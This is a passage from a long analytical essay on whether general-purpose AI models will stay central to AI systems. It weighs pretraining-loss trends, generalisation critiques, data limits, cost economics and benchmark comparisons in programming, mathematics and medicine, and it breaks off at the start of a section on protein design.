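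The formula doesn't predict which abilities come with those two percentage points. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them depend on ordinary grammar and vocabulary. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel that ends with the murderer's name. To predict that name well, a model would need to follow the plot, the clues and the motives. This is a good reason to think prediction can lead to understanding. It also shows why loss is a crude measure, because a model that learned to solve every mystery would only slightly lower its average loss over each book.

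The formula also doesn't measure the breadth of a model's abilities. Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on text similar to their models' training data, so a low loss doesn't show how well a model will do a job that nobody has written about. The claim that lower loss brings wider ability is based on experience with past models, not on the formula, and may not hold for the next one.

### The pretraining data of 2026

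Laboratories rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He thinks they only look like separate techniques for separate abilities. This is the second premise of the trajectory argument, and Pachocki has both an obvious interest in it and unusually good access to the evidence.

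OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them into the typical probability of the right token. These losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is much more predictable than ordinary text.

| Model or forecast | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
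|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Two days later, METR analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, and that measures of what the models can do didn't speed up nearly as much.

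The scaling formula doesn't predict such an acceleration. If developers multiply their computing power by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last. Something else must have changed, such as the size of the training runs, the quality of the data or the efficiency of the algorithms.

OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep decline is temporary, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

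The data could also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though it expresses doubt about this. The sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter the loss even if a model's predictions are no better. Neither problem would easily explain a sudden break in early 2026, well after that change.

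Even with these doubts, the data are hard to reconcile with the view, popular in 2024 and 2025, that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. But according to the same post, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, so most of the progress must have come from something other than better prediction.

### Can models go beyond their training?

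The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well only to cases that resemble their training examples. In one early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would guess that the rule was "copy the number", but when Marcus tested the network on odd numbers, it still gave 0 as the last digit. On this view, a larger training set doesn't cure the weakness and only leaves fewer cases that reveal it.

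In a 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus added that scaling laws are only observations and could stop holding at any time, and that predicting words well isn't the same as understanding them. The title now looks wrong, given what models have learned to do since. But he was right that the link between scale and ability could weaken, as the flat stretch in OpenAI's losses shows. Most respondents to the AAAI survey also shared his doubt that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

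His older claim, about unfamiliar cases, is harder to test because outsiders can't inspect the leading models' training data. The strongest evidence against it is probably GPT-6's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A system that could only handle close variants of its training examples should have done much worse. However, OpenAI may have trained the model on many games of the same general type, which would make the score weaker evidence of generalisation.

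Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made a related criticism in November 2025, also in an interview with Patel. He said models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are much more like the first. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected new research ideas to matter more from then on.

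This criticism combines two complaints, that models need too much practice and that what they learn doesn't carry over to new tasks. The first need not limit breadth much. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a model that needs a hundred times as much practice as a person could still end up with more skills than any person. The second complaint is a more serious problem for the trajectory argument.

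Some results from 2026 count against Sutskever's view, and others support it. He said models lacked efficient learning, but GPT-6 was usually more efficient than the typical human player in the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's models have also solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades, so they can go beyond the solutions in their training data, at least in a subject that developers have trained them on heavily. But in Epoch AI's experiment with a long board game, models hardly improved with practice, whereas Sutskever's second student would have improved.

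Sutskever told Patel that the goal should be a system like a very bright teenager, which knows little about any particular job but can learn all of them after its release. Such a system would still be a general core rather than narrow AI, but he disagrees with the scaling argument about how to build one.

### Will the data run out?

In the scaling formula, more parameters can't fully make up for a lack of text. Even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people had written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032 if their demand kept growing.

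Better data has been a major source of progress so far. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that improvements in the data had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in the models had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

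Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models mattered less. Much of that work made large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable or reducing the memory they need, and small experiments can't show that benefit. Careful filtering of data may also help small models more than large ones, which have more capacity to learn from messier text. But if better data did drive progress in pretraining, they note, that progress could stall once developers have used the whole internet, because there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed supply.

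The usual answer to a shortage of text is synthetic data, which models generate. Patel and Han didn't test how well it works. OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, the first year of Epoch AI's range, so a shortage evidently hasn't stopped progress yet.

A shortage of training data might reduce the breadth of models' abilities before it affected their loss. Developers can generate as many mathematics problems and programs as they need, because a computer can check the answers, but they have no similar way to produce reliable records of how nurses calm frightened patients or how managers deal with a failing supplier. If synthetic data came to dominate training, models might keep improving quickly, but increasingly in subjects with checkable answers.

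### General ability or a growing collection of skills?

Reinforcement learning raises the same worry more directly, because developers pick the tasks, whereas pretraining uses almost any text. If the skills a model gains this way stay close to the tasks it practised, AI has been moving back towards Ngo's task-based route, even though the skills all end up in one network.

Reinforcement learning has been powerful. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and stressed that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Faisal reports the scores Kaplan compared, which come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

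| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 had essentially the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

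The pattern extends beyond these two companies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall improvement of 13.3 points a year among the best open models. The result changed little whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which also eases the concern that OpenAI's figures reflect only a growing emphasis on programming.

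These comparisons show that models improved, but a capability index covers only the abilities its tests measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence that three had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. All three concentrated on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately pushed for improvement. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. One explanation, which fits the task-based route, is that few developers had trained models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results to compare with, so it could easily have missed a change.

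The timing of progress also points to reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, observed in late 2026 that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled once for each company's models, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. It asks whether both speedups were simply due to the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, recent trends reflect the adoption of one method and would continue only as long as developers kept finding suitable tasks for it.

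Defenders of the trajectory argument reasonably reply that practice on chosen tasks can teach habits useful elsewhere, such as checking one's work or trying another approach after a failure. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested this by training copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained with reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general ability. Models' good results in obscure programming languages and in Epoch AI's secret game also fit this reply. However, all these tasks have clear right answers, so they don't show whether the habits would help a model manage people or judge a business plan.

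AI development will probably fall between Ngo's two routes. Pretraining gives models broad knowledge and some ability to handle new tasks, and reinforcement learning then strengthens their reasoning most where developers can score it. Models should therefore keep becoming more general, but unevenly, and jobs like chief executive, Ngo's example, should be among the last to benefit. This supports a weaker form of the trajectory argument's fourth step, and specialized systems may still be useful where general training has been limited.

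Deliberate limits could shift the balance further. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree not to train models below certain losses until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that such a limit could slow progress by about half at most, if the trend among open models also holds for the leading companies. The remaining progress would depend much more on which tasks the developers chose.

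## Is it cheaper to build one general model or many specialised ones?

Whether general-purpose models stay at the centre of AI systems depends partly on what they cost. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett revised Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services, and he expected general models to be cheaper. He argued that training a new model from scratch for each service would be extremely wasteful, since a broadly trained model can apply what it has learned to almost any task.

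### Paying for general ability once

Suppose that automating each task separately costs $c$, so that $n$ tasks cost $nc$. A general model costs $F$ once, and adapting it to each task costs a smaller amount $a$, so $n$ tasks cost $F + na$. The general route is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{F}{c-a}$$

In Barnett's hypothetical example, each separate task costs $1 trillion, the general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion.

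| Tasks | Cost of separate models | Cost of one general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

Barnett concluded that AI could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. He also expected that only a few companies could afford the general models that everyone else would adapt.

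His figures assume that automating one task costs as much as creating general ability. That might be true of running a company, which draws on much of what a person knows, but it's clearly false of sorting letters. If a specialised system such as a letter sorter costs $50,000 to build from scratch, while a general model costs $1 billion plus $1,000 to adapt it to each task, the general model is cheaper only above about 20,400 tasks. That is far more tasks than a furniture company has, though fewer than there are in the whole economy.

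But the developer, not the furniture company, pays the $1 billion and tries to recover it from all its customers. Some developers even let anyone download their models for free. The furniture company only has to compare the $1,000 cost of adapting a model with the $50,000 cost of building one, along with what each would cost to run. So a general model can be cheaper even for a simple task.

For developers, $F$ is less of a one-off than the formula suggests, because competitors soon overtake any model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably paid for answering customers' queries, so it doesn't measure $F$, but it suggests how much a leading developer must keep spending.

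### Running costs favour specialists

A larger model usually does more arithmetic for every token, even on easy tasks. Barnett accepted this, and expected developers to adapt a general model and then compress it as far as the task allowed. He thought an AI chief executive would need as much generality as possible, while an AI translator could work with much less computing power.

Here is an illustrative example with made-up prices. A general model costs 1 cent per query, a specialist costs 0.1 cent, and creating the specialist costs $100,000. Each query sent to the specialist saves 0.9 cents, so it pays for itself after

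$$\frac{\$100{,}000}{\$0.009} \approx 11.1 \text{ million queries}$$

An online marketplace with a million queries a day would get its money back in eleven days. The furniture company, with 500 letters a day, would need about 61 years.

The price of AI is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

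If both prices in the example fall 13-fold, the specialist is still ten times cheaper, but it saves only 0.07 cents per query. A specialist created at that point, still for $100,000, would need about 144 million queries to pay for itself. One created today also saves less each month, so its total savings approach a limit, however long it runs. With a steady number of queries and prices that fall smoothly by a factor of $r$ each year, it pays for itself only if the company has more than

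$$11.1 \text{ million} \times \ln r$$

queries a year. The table converts this into queries per day.

| Yearly fall in both prices | Where the rate comes from | Queries a day needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | any number, eventually |
| 40% | Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*: all models on sale, adjusted for quality | 16,000 |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye: two years after AI first reaches a score | 47,000 |
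| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye: average | 78,000 |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye: just after AI first reaches a score | 131,000 |

AI learned to sort letters long ago, so the slower rates are probably more realistic for that task. The specialist would do even worse if its running cost stayed at 0.1 cents while the general model's fell 13-fold a year, because the general model would be cheaper to run after about eleven months.

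The rates in the table differ so much partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so their rate is closer to what a customer gets by switching whenever something cheaper appears. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices to estimate how the price per token of equally capable models changed across the market. His estimate is uncertain, since a yearly fall of anywhere from 10% to 59% would fit the data, and his index didn't fall between January and July 2026. He also couldn't establish that the price per completed task had fallen, although he says his task data can't test Epoch AI's result.

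*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives another estimate, that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year. Companies that always want the best model benefit little from this because, as Zhu points out, new models tend to launch at about the same price as the ones they outperform. If a company would otherwise have kept upgrading, a specialised model that can replace a leading model on some task therefore keeps saving it about as much per query.

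### The case for small specialised models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that most AI agents use far larger models than they need. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper argues that an agent mostly makes the same few kinds of request, such as extracting an order number or filling in a form for another program. Developers write long prompts to confine a broad model to this narrow work, when they could train a small model to do only that. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

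They also describe how to make the switch. The company records its agent's requests and the answers, removes private information, and groups similar requests. Once it has roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it fine-tunes a small model for each group, and repeats the process as the work changes. *NVIDIA Likes Small Language Models* reports their estimates that specialised models could take over 40–70% of the model requests in three open-source agents. These estimates are not based on results from converted agents.

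Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that larger models understand language better, even on narrow tasks. They reply that fine-tuning can make up the difference and that agents already break hard problems into simple steps. They find economies of scale harder to answer. A large provider can keep its machines busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own specialised model may sit idle overnight and still need staff to maintain it. They accept that this is a valid view and that "the jury is still out". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the specialised approach, since it advertises its own models and software for it, but it also sells the chips that run the large models.

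Idle time can easily cancel the savings. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to follow one company procedure, for $50–80 in data and computing. It estimates that each token costs about 65 times less than from a leading commercial model, and that the training pays for itself within 500 conversations. But the calculation assumes a rented processor handling 64 requests at once. That processor costs $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, whether or not anyone writes in. If the furniture company rented one for its 500 letters, it would pay 12 cents per letter, twelve times the price of the general model in the earlier example.

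Buying the hardware pays off quickly only with heavy use. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that one high-end graphics card would take about 24 years to pay for itself at a million tokens a day, and about 292 days at 30 million.

A test on a working product supports part of the NVIDIA argument. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, studied a home-automation system that makes five kinds of request to a model, from sorting a user's message to writing code for a new automation. On four of the five, they found no statistically significant difference between their best local model and two commercial ones, but the local model was clearly worse at writing code. The samples were small, however, and in all five device-switching cases where the local model and the stronger commercial model differed, the commercial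 model did better.

They then ran the system in a real building and had a person judge the results. The table leaves out three requests affected by faults in the surrounding software.

| Requests sent to the commercial model | Successes out of 43 | Spending on that model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | $2.47 |
| Only planning and writing code | 39 | $0.70 |
| None | 35 | $0 |

The mixed system did as well as the expensive one for 28% of the cost. However, Kasnesis and colleagues counted the local models as free, leaving out the cost of the computer they ran on. More importantly, the local models were small general-purpose models that nobody had fine-tuned for home automation. The experiment therefore shows that a company can often do without a large model, but not that it needs a specialised one.

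A specialised model can be very large. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026) describes a Financial Times report about a version of Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, that was fine-tuned for legal work and reportedly matched a leading model at an eleventh of the cost. Much of a saving like this may come from using a freely downloadable model rather than from specialising it. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) roughly estimates that running a large conversational assistant for a year costs about $6 million through a commercial provider and $200,000 on the operator's own machines. The $200,000 leaves out staff and the cost of developing the model, while the $6 million is based on list prices, which include the provider's profit.

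### Specialists made by general models

A company can use a general model to make a specialised one through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The furniture company could send 50,000 old letters to a large model and save its answers, which would cost $500 at 1 cent per letter. It would then train a small model to give the same answers and test it on letters not used in training. If the large model also gives a probability for each possible answer, the small one can learn more from each letter, for instance that a damage claim looked a little like a refund request.

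The large model has to be general because nobody has trained it on this company's letters. The small model can lose nearly all of that breadth and still do the job. Creating a specialised model this way requires general intelligence, but running it does not. Developers could therefore find it cheaper to use general models to produce AI, even while most of the systems in use stay narrow. Barnett similarly expected many specialised AIs, nearly all of them modified versions of a few general models.

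The general model is still useful after the specialist is finished, because some letters won't resemble the old ones. If the specialist passes one letter in ten to the general model, the average cost per letter rises from 0.1 to 0.2 cents, a fifth of the cost of using the general model for everything. But the specialist has to recognise which letters it can't handle, and small models can be very bad at this. In the home-automation tests, one of them issued commands in response to 87% of requests about devices that the building didn't have.

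Specialised models also go out of date. If the company moves into hotel bookings, it has to collect new examples and distil again. Distillation is therefore better suited to frequent, stable work, such as checking card payments for fraud, than to work that changes every few months.

### What companies use

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic up to November 2025. Among models with downloadable parameters, those with fewer than 15 billion were losing share to larger ones, the opposite of what the NVIDIA researchers hoped. But companies often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count them, so total use of small models may have grown.

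*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and finds that most use didn't go to the most capable models. Programmers chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Yet few companies matched models to tasks as the NVIDIA researchers recommend. In any given month, more than half used only one model, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work.

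Companies also spent some of the savings from falling prices on better models. The median capability score, weighted by use, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to the later journal version of the study, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

More recent figures show heavy use of cheap general models. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna handled 47% of the tokens that Azure processed for OpenRouter between July and late November 2026, but brought in only 10% of the revenue. This estimate covers one provider on one marketplace, and none of these datasets includes the fraud detectors and route planners that companies run themselves, so the data can't show whether most deployed AI is general or narrow.

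They do suggest that companies buying language models can often save money by choosing a cheaper general model, without building a specialised one. The loss in quality may be modest. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best downloadable models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. At such prices, a company may use a general model even for a job that needs only one of its skills. Washing machines contain programmable chips for a similar reason, since a mass-produced chip costs less than designing a special one.

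## When general-purpose models compete with specialised systems, which do better?

A cheap general model is a poor choice if a specialised system does the job much better. The last step of the trajectory argument, that general-purpose models will stay at the centre of AI systems, therefore depends on how the two kinds of system compare on the same tasks. Researchers have compared them in programming, mathematics, medicine, biology and robotics. General models have won most of the contests that consist of reasoning in words or code. But hardly any of the comparisons isolates the effect of breadth, because the competitors usually also differ in age, size and training budget.

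The word "specialised" also covers very different systems. A weather model learns only from records of the atmosphere, while a medical chatbot may be a general-purpose language model with a medical library attached. If such a chatbot beats ChatGPT, that is little evidence against the general core reading.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Each problem has several subtasks, and a program earns points by passing hidden tests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's models on such problems, two general-purpose and one specialised. The comparison is unusually informative because the specialised model started as a copy of one of the general-purpose models.

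That general model was o1. To make the specialist, o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and surrounded it with a selection procedure designed for the 2024 contest:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote 256 random test inputs, and the software grouped together all the programs that gave identical outputs on them.
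3. The software ranked the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests. Engineers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

o1-ioi competed under the same rules as the human contestants and scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored about 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later ran a newer general model, o3, on the same six problems. The engineers took about 1,000 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computing power, without splitting the problems into subtasks or grouping the programs as they had for o1-ioi. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

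OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no training in long reasoning) | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and three-quarters of that gain came from a hand-made selection procedure. The next general model, o3, did not use the procedure and still scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1. It had also learned part of the procedure in training. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and checked its faster program against it.

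This looks like a small example of Sutton's bitter lesson, but OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with o1-ioi's selection procedure. The experiment shows that a better model can make up for the loss of hand-made strategies, but not that the strategies had become useless. o3 also had much more reinforcement learning, including on code, so it was "general" only in the sense that the same model could do many other things.

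Hand-made selection still helps weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, took gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and added a scheme of grouping, ranking and submitting much like the one for o1-ioi. The system reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. OpenAI had already done so with general reasoning models that it hadn't trained for the contest, plus a light procedure for choosing submissions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a more specialised approach, which combines curated contest problems, synthetic reasoning data, reinforcement learning on executable programs, and repeated correction of each answer. The developers used the 2025 contest to choose their methods, so the 2026 contest is a fairer test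 of them. Teams without the strongest general model seem to catch up by specialising.

### Olympiad mathematics

In mathematics, the same change took about twelve months. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learned by reinforcement, much as AlphaZero had learned chess. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine that handled only geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

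In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, for 35 points. Both worked in ordinary English and within the human time limit. OpenAI described its model as a general-purpose reasoner. Google had given Deep Think a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems, so it had some specialised preparation.

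The problems differed between the two years, and nobody ran the old and new systems on the same set with the same budget, so a bigger AlphaProof might also have won gold in 2025. But Google itself entered a general model that year, and general models have since solved open research problems. The specialised software Lean is still used, though now more for checking proofs than for discovering them. A general model can find an argument, write it in Lean and have the computer confirm it.

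### Medicine

Doctors use both general chatbots and products made for doctors. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from the medical literature, with references, and UpToDate Expert AI does something similar for a well-known clinical reference work. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared these two products with three general models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They later repeated the comparison with newer models, and *Nature Medicine* published the result in June 2026.

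The study had three parts. The first, MedQA, consists of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The second, HealthBench, which OpenAI created, grades longer answers against criteria written by physicians. The third used 100 queries that clinicians had typed into a private version of ChatGPT at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Twelve physicians rated the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had produced them. The scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and, for the clinicians' queries, from the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026).

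| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 items | Real queries, 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models came first in every column, though on MedQA the gap between Claude and OpenEvidence was only three questions out of 500. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, did about as well as the two clinical products on the real queries.

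The first two columns are weak evidence. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have been trained on their questions. In the study's original version, an OpenAI model was the only grader on HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark, and one reviewer called this "epistemic circularity". The researchers replaced it with a panel of the same three general models that were being tested. They also had to query the clinical products through their websites, which can impose hidden limits on answers. The general models did not have this handicap.

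The researchers added the real queries in response to these criticisms, and this part of the study is much stronger because the queries were unpublished and the physicians were blinded. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products. Style may explain some of the difference. OpenEvidence did particularly badly on clarity, averaging 2.84, and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that an overall judgement favours fluent, conversational models. No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others.

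OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked to use its software to power their own medical AI and been refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

A second blinded study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the reverse. It used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one on five criteria. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models that could search the web (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8).

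OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria. On accuracy, it won 45% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, lost 15% and tied the rest. Across its three rivals, its wins exceeded its losses by an average of 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 points on source quality. GPT-5.5's answers tended to be short, which hurt its ratings, but the other three systems gave answers of about equal length.

OpenEvidence, the company under test, supplied the questions, recruited the physicians by email and paid them. But the researchers had no affiliation with the company, and one of them did the statistics without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence contacted 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) finished. About half had OpenEvidence accounts and may have found its style familiar. OpenEvidence still led among the others, but by less.

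Doctors may well ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different things, so each side may have an advantage on questions from its own kind of product. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. But this can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on those too, after finishing fourth out of five on HealthBench in the earlier study. The use of AI graders doesn't fully explain them either. When Feng and colleagues had AI models judge the OpenEvidence questions, the models' choice of the best system mostly matched the physicians'. The remaining explanations are the difference between scoring an answer against fixed criteria and choosing between two answers, and whatever the companies had changed in their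 products between the studies.

A third comparison somewhat favours the specialised systems. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested eight general and two medical systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. The two medical systems scored highest overall. Baichuan-M4 earned 56% of the available points and OpenEvidence 45%, narrowly ahead of the best general model, Kimi-K3, whose score also rounds to 45%. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on cases that stated the clinical question but first on laboratory reports where the system had to notice the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues warn against generalising about medical systems from two examples.

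All these studies compare products, and none isolates the effect of specialising. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are built on language models. Neither company publishes which model it uses. If OpenEvidence contains a general-purpose model, Feng and colleagues measured the value of what the company added, such as its medical sources and the format of its answers. They attribute the result to "targeted engineering and customization" and don't claim that general models lack the ability.

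A cleaner test is to compare a specialised model with the general one it came from. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* does this for MedGemma, which Google made by further training its small general model, Gemma 3, on medical data. MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images and lost only a little of Gemma's general ability. The smallest version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. The advantage is less clear on written questions. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the larger MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless.

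### Protein design

Protein design should suit specialised systems, because it works with three-dimensional coordinates instead of sentences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and many drugs are proteins that stick to a particular target in the body. To design such a protein, called a binder, researchers usually choose a shape that fits the target, find a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, filter out the weak candidates and test the rest in a laboratory. RFdiffusion, a neural network trained on known protein structures, was published in 2023 and became a standard tool for choosing the shape.

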